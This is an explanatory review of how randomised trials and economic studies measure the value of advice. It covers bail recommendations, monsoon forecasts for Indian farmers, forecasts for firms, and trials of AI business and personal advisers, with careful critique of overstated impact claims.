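When the correct choice isn't obvious, researchers may ask experts to rate people's choices. Those experts should not know how the choices turned out. *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) gave students descriptions of medical decisions and gambles, along with their outcomes. The students knew they had all the information the decision-maker had, yet they rated the thinking better when the outcome was good. One of the original experiments had 20 participants, and *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) repeated it with 692 and found the same bias.

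Luck also distorts users' hindsight feedback, because a baker who gets good advice but has bad luck will probably rate the advice badly. Averages over many people are still informative if their luck is independent, because good and bad luck then balance out between the groups.

### Outcomes that appear only after some choices

Some decisions prevent anyone from observing the outcome that would show whether they were right. If a judge sets bail, nobody learns whether the defendant would have stayed out of trouble without it. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) shows how random assignment gets around part of this problem. The study covered bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge either released people on a signature, without a deposit, or required cash bail. In a randomly chosen half of the cases, the judge saw a recommendation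 based on an algorithm's risk scores.

In an invented example, the judge alone releases 75 of every 100 people on a signature, of whom 55 stay out of trouble and 20 are arrested again. With the recommendation, the judge releases 70, of whom 52 stay out of trouble and 18 are arrested again. Because assignment was random, the number of people who would stay out of trouble if released is the same in both groups, apart from chance. The judge with the recommendation released three fewer of these people, so must have set bail unnecessarily for three more. The researchers can calculate this difference without knowing how many people had bail set unnecessarily in either group.

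The recommendation therefore prevents two mistaken releases and causes three unnecessary bail decisions. If an unnecessary bail decision is ℓ times as bad as a mistaken release, the total harm changes by 3ℓ − 2, and the recommendation helps only if ℓ is below two-thirds. As with frost warnings, someone has to judge how bad one error is relative to the other.

In the actual data on 1,891 first arrests, the judge agreed with the recommendation 5.6 percentage points more often when the judge could see it, but the rate of mistakes did not change significantly. These interim results cover about 40% of the trial's cases, and Ben-Michael and colleagues present them as an illustration of the method.

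The researchers could also estimate a range for how the algorithm would have done alone, since they knew what it recommended in every case. It would have set unnecessary bail more often than the judge. An important limitation is that the method defines the right decision by what a person would do if released on a signature, and ignores whether bail would have prevented the offence. It also assumes that the recommendation affects defendants only through the judge's decision. This assumption fails if the judge tells defendants about the recommendation and they behave differently as a result.

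### Dropout and answers that please the researcher

People who leave a trial can distort its results. Suppose the lease assistant has no effect, and 20 of every 100 shops fail in both groups. If half of the failed owners in the advised group are too embarrassed to answer the final survey, the researchers see ten failures among 90 shops, or 11%, against 20% in the comparison group, and the assistant appears to have nearly halved the failure rate. Researchers can reduce this problem by collecting several ways to reach each person, but not by recruiting more participants. McKenzie also suggests using administrative records, which can show that a business closed even if its owner never replies.

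Records also reduce bias among the participants who do answer. Someone who has had a year of free advice may say, out of politeness or because she liked the assistant, that she followed it and that it worked. Her approval then affects a measure that was supposed to be independent of it. A signed lease, a seed receipt or a tax return is less prone to this problem. If a survey is the only option, interviewers should not know who received the advice, and they should ask both groups about their business before mentioning any assistant.

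## What field trials found about forecasts for farmers

In much of India, farmers have to choose crops and buy seed and fertiliser before they know when the monsoon will arrive. An early monsoon gives them a longer growing season, which suits cash crops such as cotton, while a late one lowers yields. In *The value of forecasts*, Burlig, Jina and colleagues (2025) report a randomised trial in 250 villages in the state of Telangana in 2022, which tested whether forecasts of the monsoon's arrival help farmers.

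The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research issued the forecast about 40 days before the rains. The team offered it in 100 randomly chosen villages, insurance against a late monsoon in another 50, and neither in the remaining 100. It surveyed about five households per village. It left out heavily irrigated villages, where the monsoon's timing matters less, so the results apply mainly to farmers who depend on rain.

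Farmers heard the monsoon forecast along with its track record. It had come within a week of the monsoon's actual start in 37 of the past 50 years, including each of the last ten. For 2022, it predicted that the rains would start between June 11 and 19, pause, and resume after June 29. The rains followed this pattern closely.

To measure beliefs, the team asked each farmer to spread ten beans across two-week periods, putting more on the more likely ones. The average farmer was about right before hearing the forecast, but some expected the rains up to four weeks earlier than others. A few weeks later, beliefs in the forecast villages were 26% closer to the forecast than those in the comparison villages. That was a shift of only about two and a half days, so farmers gave the forecast some weight but mostly kept their own views.

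### Why the average effect was close to zero

The same forecast was bad news for a farmer who had expected an early monsoon and good news for one who had expected a late one, so Burlig and colleagues divided farmers into three groups by when they had expected the monsoon to arrive. The table compares farmers offered the forecast with comparison farmers who had similar expectations.

| Effect of the forecast | Expected an early monsoon | Expected an average monsoon | Expected a late monsoon |
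|---|---|---|---|
| Land cultivated | −22% | −3% | +21% |
| Share planting a cash crop | +1.5 points | +4.5 points | +17 points |
| Spending on seed, fertiliser and labour | −9% | −4% | +31% |
| Index of farm investment | −0.08 SD | +0.03 SD | +0.31 SD |
| Farm output | −25% | −16% | +22% |
| Farm profit | −$401 | −$119 | −$65 |
| Profit from other businesses | +$80 | +$17 | −$44 |

The pessimists' higher investment and the optimists' smaller area of land are the clearest results. None of the profit figures is statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

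Cultivated land fell by an average of 0.12 hectares, or about 6%, among all farmers offered the forecast, which could easily be due to chance. If the trial had reported only this average, farmers would have appeared to ignore the forecast.

A forecast can benefit farmers without changing the average area they plant. Suppose three farmers should each plant 2 hectares this year, and each loses $100 for every hectare above or below that. The optimist plans to plant 3, the pessimist 1, and the third farmer 2. If a forecast persuades all three to plant 2, together they are $200 better off, but the average is still 2 hectares.

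The effects offset each other in 2022 because the forecast fell near the middle of farmers' beliefs. A forecast of a very early monsoon would have been good news for most farmers and would probably have raised average investment. A forecast of a very late monsoon would have lowered it. The direction of the average effect depends on the year, even if the forecast is equally valuable every time, so researchers need to ask people what they believe before giving them advice.

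The team planned two groups, optimists and pessimists, but switched to three because about 40% of farmers' expectations fell within the forecast's range of dates. Changing the groups after seeing data can produce misleading results, but two other ways of using prior beliefs, including one without groups, gave a similar pattern.

Results from the insurance villages show that higher investment is a poor measure of success. Insurance raised the investment index by 0.13 SD, mostly because farmers who expected an early monsoon invested more. It made acting on that mistaken belief safer. Farmers with the same expectation who got the forecast instead cut back, because the forecast partly corrected their belief. Despite investing more, insured farmers scored no higher than the comparison group on an index of welfare that season.

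### Whether farmers were better off

In Aitken and colleagues' framework, a farmer who understands a calibrated forecast and changes her plans because of it gains on average. The harvest results are harder to interpret because heavy floods struck in early July, after planting. More than half of the farmers reported losses from flooding or storms, and pessimists who had expanded because of the forecast had more to lose.

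Among farmers who reported no such losses, the forecast lowered optimists' farm profits by $341 and raised pessimists' by $498. These changes are consistent with their planting decisions, but both figures are very imprecise, and the team had not planned the comparison in advance. A later version of the paper, *Beliefs, forecasts, and investments* (Burlig, Jina and colleagues, 2025), reports that pessimists who escaped the floods produced 57% more, a result unlikely to be due to chance.

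The main evidence that the forecast had value comes from household welfare. Burlig and colleagues measured this across all farmers because an accurate forecast should help both optimists and pessimists. Food consumption rose by 7%, or $0.87 per person over 30 days. An index that also included other spending, assets, livestock and savings rose by 0.06 SD. They compare this with 0.02 SD for emergency loans and 0.11 SD for access to irrigation in other studies, though those studies built their indices differently.

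These gains are plausible but far from certain. If the forecast had no effect, chance would produce differences this large about one time in 20 or 25. After the team corrected for testing five components of welfare, the rise in food consumption was no longer significant. The trial was also small for an effect of this size. The standard error of the index was about 0.03 SD, so by the 2.8 rule the trial could reliably detect only effects above about 0.08 SD. A significant estimate below that threshold tends to be too high.

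The optimists' results are particularly puzzling because their welfare index rose the most, by 0.14 SD, although their farm profits fell. A research brief, Burlig, Jina and colleagues' *Long-Range Forecasts as Climate Adaptation* (2025), reports that the optimists' net savings rose by more than $560, partly because they halved their debts. It concludes that they gave up unprofitable farming for better work. That may be right, but the final survey took place in November, when some farmers hadn't yet sold their crops. A farmer who had planted less would owe less at that point even if she would eventually earn less. Farmers who received bad news also reported somewhat worse mental health, which the index doesn't include.

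Even a precise estimate for 2022 would not measure the forecast's full decision value, because the forecast was right that year and the trial could not measure the losses from a wrong one. On its 50-year record, the forecast is wrong about 27% of the time. Its expected value is positive only if the average loss in a wrong year is less than 2.7 times the average gain in a right one (0.73/0.27). A wrong forecast could also reduce the value of later good ones, since Surendra, Cole and Harigaya (2025) found that farmers' longer-term trust depends partly on the accuracy of the first forecasts they receive.

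The Telangana farmers seemed able to judge the forecast separately from their luck. The forecast had predicted when the monsoon would start, not whether it would flood. Farmers' trust in it rose during the season, and those harmed by the flood trusted it slightly more than the others did, at 7.1 versus 6.8 on a ten-point scale.

The team offered farmers the forecast through a procedure that gave them a reason to state the most they would pay. The average was $1.08 for the forecast and $1.29 for the insurance, although the insurance paid out up to $190. The measured rise in food consumption is worth more than $4 a month to a household of five, so if the rise is real, farmers were willing to pay much less than the forecast was worth. One reason may be that they expected to hear it from a neighbour for free.

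### The claim that forecasts nearly doubled incomes

In September 2025, Google employees Graham and Hoyer (2025) wrote in *How AI is helping 38 million farmers with advance weather predictions* that a University of Chicago study had found that advance forecasts brought farmers "an almost doubling of their annual income." The Indian newspaper The Hindu repeated the claim, and the University of Chicago posted part of The Hindu's article on its website.

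Neither text names the study. The most likely source is an earlier University of Chicago press release about the Telangana trial. The release uses very similar words but reports "an almost doubling of their business profits", and this applies only to the non-farm businesses of farmers who had expected an early monsoon, about a third of the sample.

The 2025 papers don't support even the narrower claim. This group's estimated gain in business profits is $80, about 48% of the comparison group's $166 average, and chance could easily explain it. Only 14% of comparison households had such a business. The same farmers' estimated farm profits fell by $401, so their estimated farm and business profits together fell by $321.

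The press release also says that four out of seven of these farmers newly owned a business. The paper's estimate is an increase in ownership of about six percentage points, which isn't significant either. The release may have misreported a percentage increase in ownership as a share of farmers.

Some of the difference comes from revisions to the analysis. *Long-range forecasts as climate adaptation* (2024), an early draft by Burlig, Jina and colleagues, found that farmers' beliefs moved 22% closer to the forecast, compared with 26% in later versions. It reported food and other consumption separately for optimists and pessimists, and found no significant change in either group. But no version of the paper found that forecasts doubled farmers' incomes.

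### Trials in other places

The Innovation Commission's *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence to Empower Farmers with Weather Information* (2025) reviews the wider evidence and reports that five of six randomised trials found that forecasts changed what farmers did. The Commission's staff work at a University of Chicago laboratory that also helped with India's forecast programme, so they have an interest in the results.

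The trials include work by Rudder and Viviano in Pakistan, Fosu and colleagues in Ghana, Yegbemey and colleagues in Benin, Camacho and Conover in Colombia, Fafchamps and Minten in Maharashtra, India, and Cole and colleagues in Odisha, India. The review also covers a non-randomized study by Rosenzweig and Udry, which followed the same Indian farmers through years with different official forecasts.

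| Study | What farmers received | What the study found | Type of outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosenzweig and Udry, India | Official forecast of total monsoon rain | More investment after good forecasts, in areas where the forecast was more accurate | Choices |
| Rudder and Viviano, Pakistan | Weather forecasts | Less spraying and irrigation when heavy rain was forecast | Choices |
| Fosu and colleagues, Ghana | Forecasts by text message | Planting and spraying timed for days with light rain | Choices |
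| Yegbemey and colleagues, Benin | Forecasts by text message | Lower labour costs and higher yields | Costs and yields |
| Camacho and Conover, Colombia | Weather and price information by text message | Labour costs lower by over $103 per farmer, an imprecise estimate | Costs |
| Fafchamps and Minten, Maharashtra | Up to 100 messages a month on weather, prices and crops | No change in behaviour | Choices |
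| Cole and colleagues, Odisha | Farming advice based on the weather | Profits higher by $4.50 to $13 on average, and by $30 to $47 where rain was excessive | Profits |

Rosenzweig and Udry's result suggests that farmers learn which forecasts are worth using. According to Burlig and colleagues, the official forecast of total rainfall is unrelated to actual rainfall in much of India. Farmers in those areas are right to ignore it, so a finding that they did not change their behaviour would be evidence of good judgement.

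The null result in Maharashtra may have a different explanation. According to the review, farmers may have missed the forecasts among the many other messages. If so, the trial measured the value of a crowded message service, and even an accurate forecast couldn't have helped farmers who never noticed it.

In Odisha, farmers benefited mostly where too much rain fell. A trial of the same service in a mild year might have found almost no benefit.

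The review puts the monetary gain from forecasts at $5 to $141 per farmer, in 2023 dollars. This range spans the central estimates from the trials in Colombia, Odisha, Pakistan and Benin, so it doesn't reflect the uncertainty within each estimate, which was large in Colombia. It leaves out Telangana, where the review reports food consumption and welfare instead of money, and Maharashtra, where farmers changed nothing. Counting Maharashtra as zero would lower the bottom of the range to $0.

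The four trials also measured different outcomes. Some of the gains are lower costs and others are higher profits, and a farmer who spends less on labour isn't better off if she loses as much at harvest. The messages in Colombia included prices and those in Odisha included farming advice, so neither trial isolates the value of the weather forecast.

### Sharing between neighbours

If farmers pass forecasts on, one message can help several households. The review reports that in Pakistan, farmers with more neighbours who received forecasts were more likely to discuss the weather and adjust their work, even if they received no forecast themselves. A trial there that compared farmers who received forecasts with neighbours who did not would understate the benefit.

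To test whether farmers shared the forecast, Burlig and colleagues asked roughly 300 farmers in Telangana, outside the trial's main sample, when they expected the monsoon. Those in forecast villages had similar beliefs to those in comparison villages, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out some sharing. The forecast was also new that year, and farmers may be more likely to pass on a forecast, or to believe a neighbour's, once it has been right a few times.

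Sharing a forecast can also have effects that a small trial misses. If a forecast of a long season leads a few hundred farmers to plant more cotton, the price of cotton won't change. If it leads millions to do so, the price may fall, and farmers who never saw the forecast will lose money. Consumers would gain from cheaper crops, but farmers would gain less than they did in the trial.

A 2024 pilot was designed to measure sharing on a larger scale. Precision Development (PxD), a non-profit that sends advice to farmers' phones, worked with India's agriculture ministry to send forecasts to 9.45 million people. According to PxD's *Weather Forecast Dissemination 2024*, the partners randomly assigned sub-districts of Telangana to have either 30% or 90% of farmers receive the Potsdam Institute's forecast. If farmers without the forecast change their plans more in the 90% areas, sharing is the likely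 reason. For a separate forecast of total rainfall, the partners did not message a randomly chosen group of 1,000 to 2,000 farmers in each district.

The pilot also included interviews with about 2,500 Telangana farmers around harvest time, covering their income, consumption and finances. These interviews could provide evidence on the forecast's value as well as on sharing, but the partners would be comparing areas with more coverage to areas with less, not areas with the forecast to areas without it.

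### India's forecasts to 38 million farmers

In 2025, India's agriculture ministry sent AI-based forecasts of the monsoon's arrival to about 38 million farmers in 13 states. The forecasts combined two AI weather models, Google's NeuralGCM and ECMWF's AIFS, with more than a century of Indian rainfall records. The monsoon reached southern India early that year, which led many people to expect an early start elsewhere. It then stalled for almost three weeks, as the forecasts had predicted.

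Sending the messages cost less than half a cent per farmer, according to the Innovation Commission. The full cost, including producing the forecasts and testing the messages, was about 2.7 cents per farmer, or roughly $1 million. The partners used focus groups and compared alternative wordings to find messages that farmers understood. But showing that farmers understand a message doesn't show that following it makes them better off.

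In call-centre surveys in the states of Madhya Pradesh and Bihar, between 31% and 52% of farmers said they had adjusted their planting decisions, including when to sow and what to plant. Agri Times' *Government pilots AI-based local monsoon forecasting to aid Kharif sowing* (2026) reports these figures from a minister's reply to parliament. The government's own call centres asked farmers about the government's messages. The surveys had no comparison group, and some farmers would have changed their plans anyway when the rains stopped.

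In the University of Chicago's *Artificial Intelligence Is Helping Indian Farmers Adapt to Climate Change*, the economist Michael Kremer says the programme probably generates more than $100 for farmers for each dollar spent. Kremer co-directs the university initiative behind the forecasts. At a cost of 2.7 cents per farmer, his estimate requires an average gain of $2.70. If only the 31% to 52% of farmers who reported changing their plans gained anything, each would need to gain about $5 to $9, which is near the bottom of the range from earlier trials. The estimate is therefore reasonable, but it is a projection, not a measurement of what farmers gained in 2025.

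One part of the 2025 programme, in Odisha, did use random assignment. PxD's *Monsoon Onset Forecast Dissemination to Farmers in India* reports that farmers in 57 areas received the forecast by voice call and text message, while those in 61 other areas received only the text. PxD surveyed about 1,000 farmers in each group about their planting decisions, costs and harvests. Because both groups received the forecast, this comparison measures only the effect of adding the voice call, and it would find no effect if farmers had already learned everything they needed from the texts.

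The figure of 38 million therefore measures reach, and the survey results roughly measure changed choices. The Telangana trial remains the more direct evidence of value, but it tested the Potsdam Institute's forecast, not the AI forecasts that the ministry sent. For 2026, the government planned to run the forecasts through its own national system and add models from the Indian Institute of Tropical Meteorology. If these models are more accurate, the forecasts should become more valuable, but how much farmers gain in any given year will still depend partly on what they already believed. In 2025, many people wrongly expected an early monsoon, so a correct forecast could prevent more mistakes than in a year when most farmers guessed right.

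## What studies found about forecasts for firms

Firms use forecasts to decide how many people to hire, how much to invest and when to start a job. Researchers have rarely assigned forecasts to firms at random. They more often compare how firms respond to weather they could and could not foresee, or match companies' forecasts with their financial accounts.

### Economic forecasts for New Zealand firms

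*The Effect of Macroeconomic Uncertainty on Firm Decisions* (Kumar, Gorodnichenko and Coibion, 2022) describes a randomised trial inside a 2021 survey of about 4,000 New Zealand firms. Interviewers first asked managers about their plans and expectations. They then told one group that professional forecasters expected the economy to grow by 4% that year. They told a second group that the optimistic and pessimistic forecasts were 3.1 percentage points apart, gave a third group both facts, and told a fourth nothing. About half of the firms answered a second survey six months later.

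Managers who heard the 4% figure moved their own growth forecasts almost all the way to it, and each of the three messages made managers less uncertain about growth on average. The lower uncertainty seems to have affected decisions much more than the growth figure did. The team estimates that it led firms to employ about 2.5% more people than they had planned and to raise prices by 0.4% more. Their sales were nearly 4% higher than those of firms that got no message, and they were at least 8 percentage points more likely to invest in major new technology or open new premises. Firms with fewer than ten workers adjusted employment over four times as much as those with more than 30.

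These results show that forecasts change what firms do, but hiring and investment are costs until they pay off. Sales rose while operating margins barely changed, which suggests higher operating profits. But the margins leave out overheads, such as rent on new premises, and firms may have taken some of the extra sales from rivals. None of these studies measured profits, but a trial of an AI business adviser in Kenya did.

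Greater certainty also helps only managers who were too uncertain before. The second message described how much forecasters disagreed, but forecasters who agree can all be wrong.

### Forecasts of El Niño and rain

El Niño is a warming of the equatorial Pacific that recurs irregularly and changes the weather in distant places. Since 1989, the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) has published forecasts of it several months ahead. *Improving Climate Damage Estimates by Accounting for Adaptation* (Shrader, 2021) studied how these forecasts affected 1,214 American boats fishing for albacore tuna in the North Pacific, where El Niño usually means poor fishing.

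A forecast of a moderate El Niño lowered a boat's monthly catch by 85%, about three times the 28% drop caused by the El Niño itself. These estimates come from a linear model and add up to more than 100%, so they are a better guide to the relative size of the two effects than to the actual fall in catch.

A forecast can reduce the catch and still benefit the boats, because they also cut their costs. When crews expected poor conditions, they fished for fewer hours and days, used fewer lines, and were more likely to stay out of the fishery. Suppose a trip in bad conditions would bring in $5,000 worth of fish and cost $6,000 in fuel and wages. A skipper who stays in port because of the forecast loses $5,000 in revenue but is $1,000 better off. The boats probably gained this way, but Shrader had full cost records for only 35 of them, over a few years, and did not measure the gain in profit.

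Rain stops builders pouring cement, and their contracts usually make them bear the cost of delays. Downey, Lind and Shrader (2021), in *Adjusting to Rain Before It Falls*, used the fact that El Niño gives some places earlier warning of rain than others. Its effect on rainfall is twice as strong after six months as after one month in Yuma, Arizona, but only half as strong in Phoenix. Across 633 local labour markets from 1990 to 2016, construction employment fell nearly five times as much in response to rain predictable six months ahead as to rain predictable only one month ahead.

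To estimate what the extra notice is worth, the team fitted a model of local labour markets to these responses. In the model, six months' notice spares builders 80% of the profit they would lose with one month's notice, and they would pay 3.6 months of typical profits to learn about rainfall five months sooner. These are model estimates from a draft paper, and nobody observed firms paying or earning that much. According to the abstract of the published version, *Adjusting to Rain Before It Falls* (2023), adjusting to rain costs builders 10% of a month's profit with one month's notice and less than 1% with six. These figures cover only the cost of adjusting, so they don't contradict the larger estimates, but anyone quoting either set should say which it is.

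The draft also finds that earlier forecasts leave construction workers worse off, because builders avoid losses largely by passing them on to workers. The forecasts' value to firms is therefore greater than their overall value to everyone affected.

Charoenwong and Tomar (2026), in *Do Firms Adapt to Seasonal Climate Forecasts?*, looked directly at the profits of listed American companies. They separated changes in NOAA's seasonal forecasts from the weather that the forecasts had missed. Unexpectedly wet or dry seasons lowered operating profitability, while predicted ones had little effect or a positive one. If the two kinds of weather are otherwise alike, this difference measures the value of advance notice. A few industries showed the opposite pattern, and many estimates for single industries are imprecise. In a survey of 1,095 managers, only 50 to 60% thought their firm was probably or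 definitely aware of such forecasts, so the average effect across firms probably understates the benefit to those that used them.

### Forecast errors and profits in Japan

In *Firm Performance and Macro Forecast Accuracy*, Tanaka, Bloom and colleagues matched 25 years of economic forecasts by more than 1,000 large Japanese firms with the firms' accounts. Firms were less profitable when they had been too optimistic or too pessimistic about the economy, but they were less productive only when they had been too optimistic. This makes sense if optimistic firms end up with staff and machines they can't fully use, while pessimistic firms keep their smaller workforce busy but miss profitable sales.

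The correlation does not show whether better forecasts would have raised profits. More productive and older firms also forecast more accurately, so good management could explain both the accuracy and the profits. However, the results were generally stronger among firms whose business depends more on the state of the economy, which favours a causal explanation because forecast errors should hurt those firms more.

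Even then, the cost of these errors would be only an upper limit on what a real adviser could save.

### Attempts to improve firms' own forecasts

*Rationalizing Firm Forecasts* (Bloom, Codreanu and Fletcher, 2025) tested whether firms can learn to forecast better. The study surveyed 6,594 American firms between 2019 and 2024, half of which had two employees or fewer. A payments company took part, and its records showed each firm's actual sales through the company. Owners forecast those sales for the next three months and usually won a prize if they came within 10%.

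Owners won only 18% of the time, although in one survey they put their chance of winning at 63% on average. Their sales forecasts were 16% too high on average, and 39% of outcomes fell outside the range between an owner's lowest and highest scenarios. Owners would have won slightly more often by using the previous quarter's sales as their forecast.

The team then ran four randomised experiments.

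| What owners received | Change in the share of forecasts within 10% | Improvement in later surveys |
|---|---|---|
| A request to check recent sales on the payments company's dashboard | +2 points, from 17.2% | None |
| A larger prize, up to $400 | +0.9 points per extra $100 | None |
| Practice on up to ten made-up businesses | No measurable change | None |
| Prompts to think through different scenarios first | No measurable change | None |

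Prizes above $200 removed almost all of the average optimism but barely improved accuracy, because most of the error came from individual owners forecasting far too high or far too low. The dashboard was free and took less than a minute to check, and Bloom and colleagues estimate that checking it earned owners about $300 an hour in extra prizes. Yet owners whom the team had asked to check it did not forecast any better in the next survey. The team suggests as one explanation that owners are too confident to think outside help would improve their forecasts. If so, how often people come back for advice is a poor measure of its decision value, because people who would benefit may not return.

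The owners' overconfidence also makes the New Zealand results harder to interpret, because a message that made such owners even surer of their sales forecasts could lead them to hire people they don't need.

Bloom and colleagues also used the two experiments that improved accuracy to estimate whether better forecasting improves a firm's performance. The estimates pointed towards higher sales, growth, productivity and survival, but were smaller than the correlation between accuracy and performance would suggest. The gains in accuracy were so small that this is a weak test, but it gives some reason to suspect that correlations like the Japanese one overstate the benefit of better forecasts.

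### When every firm has the forecast

The private value of a forecast is what it is worth to one firm when everyone else's information stays the same. Its total value is the sum of gains and losses to everyone affected when many firms use it. Lave (1963), in *The Value of Better Weather Information to the Raisin Industry*, showed that the two can differ greatly. California growers dry their grapes in September and October, when rain can damage them. Lave calculated that perfect rain forecasts three weeks ahead would be worth $90.95 per acre to a grower if no one else received them. Multiplying that by the number of bearing acres in 1960 gives $20.3 million.

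But if every grower saves her crop, there are more raisins to sell. Demand for raisins is inelastic, meaning buyers won't take many more unless the price falls a lot. Lave found that the lower price would outweigh the larger harvest, so better forecasts would reduce the industry's profits, at least in the short run.

In a hypothetical market, 100 growers each have ten tons of grapes drying. Rain will spoil two of those tons for any grower without a forecast. The price is $300 a ton if 800 tons reach the market, and it drops by $50 for every extra 100 tons.

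| Growers with the forecast | Price per ton | Income with the forecast | Income without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $300 | – | $2,400 |
| One | $299 | $2,990 | $2,392 |
| Half | $250 | $2,500 | $2,000 |
| All | $200 | $2,000 | – |

The first grower to get the forecast gains $590. When all the growers have it, each is $400 worse off than when none of them has it. A grower can't avoid this loss by ignoring the forecast, because she would then have only eight tons to sell at the low price.

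A randomised trial could miss this loss. Suppose researchers gave the forecast to half of these growers. Growers with the forecast would gain $100 and those without it would lose $400, but the researchers would compare their incomes of $2,500 and $2,000 and conclude that the forecast raised incomes by $500. They would have to compare whole markets with and without the forecast to detect the loss.

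When every grower has the forecast, buyers save $100 on each of the 800 tons they would have bought anyway, and gain about another $10,000 from the additional 200 tons. Their $90,000 gain exceeds the growers' $40,000 loss, so the forecast has positive total value in this example even though it harms the growers who use it. In the real industry, growers could move land and labour into other crops, but demand for those crops was also inelastic in the short run, and Lave concluded that the result would be a net loss.

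*The Equilibrium Effects of Improved Climate Forecasting* (Babcock, 1987) points out that Lave did not consider how growers would respond once they knew that better forecasts lower prices. In Babcock's model, growers who expect good weather also expect a glut. If demand is inelastic, they then use less of inputs such as fertiliser, and they use more when they expect bad weather. Harvests therefore vary less, and growers have fewer of the small harvests that earned them the most because prices were high. *The Value of Weather Information in Market Equilibrium* (Babcock, 1990) concludes that better forecasts can harm farmers when demand is inelastic, even if they grow less on average.

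Private value is still a reasonable guide if forecasts reach only a small part of the market, or if buyers readily take more at a slightly lower price. In Shrader's study, for instance, El Niño hardly changed the price of albacore. But an AI assistant that recommended the same street to every baker in town could easily make its own recommendation wrong.

People still quote the sum that Lave warned against. A Colorado State University web page in *By the Numbers* (Barosh, 2025) puts the value of rain forecasts to raisin growers at about $20 million in 1963 dollars, or $206 million today. It doesn't mention that Lave expected growers' profits to fall.

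### How researchers usually value forecasts

*The Economic Value of Weather Forecasts*, a World Bank review by Farkas, Linsenmeier and colleagues (2025), covers 175 journal articles and 15 policy reports on agriculture, energy, transport and disaster risk. Most of the studies used theoretical models, some were observational, and experiments were the least common.

The theoretical studies tended to report significantly larger values, probably partly because models often assume that users receive the forecast, understand it and can act on it. The review found that forecasts often don't reach people, don't suit their needs, or come when people can do little in response. Researchers may also build models mainly for decisions where forecasts obviously matter, which would raise the average value even if every model were right.

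Estimates varied by several orders of magnitude even within a single part of a sector, so an average across studies would be a poor guide to the value of any particular forecast. Governments might use the policy reports to decide how much to spend on forecasting, but these reports mostly relied on rough calculations or figures from earlier reports rather than on the journal articles.

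## What trials found about advice from AI assistants

Researchers have tested AI advice on business owners, people with personal problems, members of the public assessing symptoms, and clinicians. People often acted on the advice, but none of the large trials found a clear average improvement in outcomes. The trials used GPT-4, GPT-4o or models of a similar age. Newer models have since overtaken these, so findings about the models' knowledge may be more out of date than findings about how people used the advice.

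### Business owners in Kenya

*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 trial with 640 Kenyan owners of small businesses, such as poultry farms, fast-food joints and internet cafés. About half got a GPT-4 business adviser on WhatsApp, which answered each question with three to five suggestions. The others got standard training guides. Almost nobody later mentioned the guides when describing changes to their business, so the trial came close to comparing the adviser with no help. Owners reported their revenue and profit in three surveys before the advice and four in the two months after it.

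On average, the adviser had no clear effect. The 2024 draft put the effect at 0.05 SD, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.06 to 0.16. For monthly profit, that range is roughly a 7% decrease to a 17% increase. The adviser cost only a few dollars per person, so a 5% increase in profit, or about $8 a month, would have covered its cost. The trial was too small to reliably detect an increase of that size.

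As planned in advance, the team separately analyzed businesses that started with below-median and above-median performance. The published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports that the assistant made weak performers do nearly 10% worse and may have made strong performers do over 15% better. The evidence for the gain is weaker than for the loss, because chance would produce a gap as large as the one seen among strong performers about one time in 14 even if the assistant had no effect on them. The summary of the team's article for managers, *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest* (2026), gives the 15% gain without mentioning this uncertainty.

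The team's explanation for the gap has changed. In the first 2024 draft, they concluded that weak performers did worse because they asked for help with harder tasks. In a later draft and the published version, they reported instead that both groups had asked similar questions and received similar advice, but had carried out different parts of it. Strong performers more often made changes specific to their business, such as finding another source of power during blackouts, while weak performers turned to generic remedies. In Otis and colleagues' online appendix, about 53% of weak performers with the assistant mentioned discounts or advertising among their recent changes, compared with 41% of those without it.

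Discounts and advertising can't easily explain the whole loss. If it came only from the extra 12 owners in every 100 who tried them, each would have had to lose around 80% of their income. Strong performers without the assistant mentioned discounts and advertising even more often, at 55%, so these aren't bad for every business. More plausibly, weak performers picked the wrong suggestions for their circumstances, but the evidence for this is an exploratory analysis of short written answers. This would be an example of what Guo and colleagues call discrimination loss, which comes from failing to tell good advice from bad. The trial team had warned users that some suggestions might be wrong and encouraged them to think carefully about which to carry out, so a warning alone doesn't seem to prevent such mistakes.

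The closest the trial came to measuring approval was asking owners to rate how easy it was to get business advice and how good that advice was, across all their sources. The assistant had no clear effect on these ratings among either weak or strong performers. A developer relying on them would not have learned that the assistant was costing one group money.

*Improving Entrepreneurial Skills by Practicing with AI* (2026) tested Vantage, an AI practice tool for entrepreneurship students. The 36 students who had it scored 67.6% on their final business plans, compared with 60.5% for the 16 without it, a difference of 0.62 SD. With so few students, the trial could reliably detect only differences above about 0.84 SD, so its estimate is probably too high. Because the trial didn't measure profits, it also can't show whether the better plans would have led to better businesses.

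### Personal problems

In July 2025, the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, recruited a broadly representative sample of 2,302 UK adults to talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025, *People readily follow personal advice from AI*). Eight in nine participants, chosen at random, discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, and the rest talked about a hobby. The model was the May 2024 version, with an added filter that replaced potentially harmful replies.

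Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of the people who had discussed a problem with the assistant said they had followed its advice. The assistant also made suggestions to people who talked about hobbies, and 59.5% of them said they had followed its advice. People were about as willing to follow advice with serious consequences as advice with minor ones. Both figures rely on participants' own reports, and a wish to please the researchers may have raised them.

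Participants also rated whether the advice they followed had made them feel better, and the average rating was about the same for advice about personal problems and advice about hobbies. A well-being score combining ten questionnaires on topics such as mood, anxiety and sleep showed no lasting difference between the two groups. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored 0.09 lower than those who had discussed a hobby. By the follow-up, they scored only 0.02 lower, which could easily be chance. People who followed the advice improved more than those who didn't, but this was just as true for advice about hobbies, so it may only show that people who are ready to make changes tend to feel better.

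The trial of one 20-minute session was large enough to detect quite a small average change, although the team did not formally calculate the sample size it needed. At follow-up, the plausible range for the difference was −0.07 to 0.04. Scores of this kind usually have an SD close to 1, so an average benefit above about 0.04 SD is unlikely.

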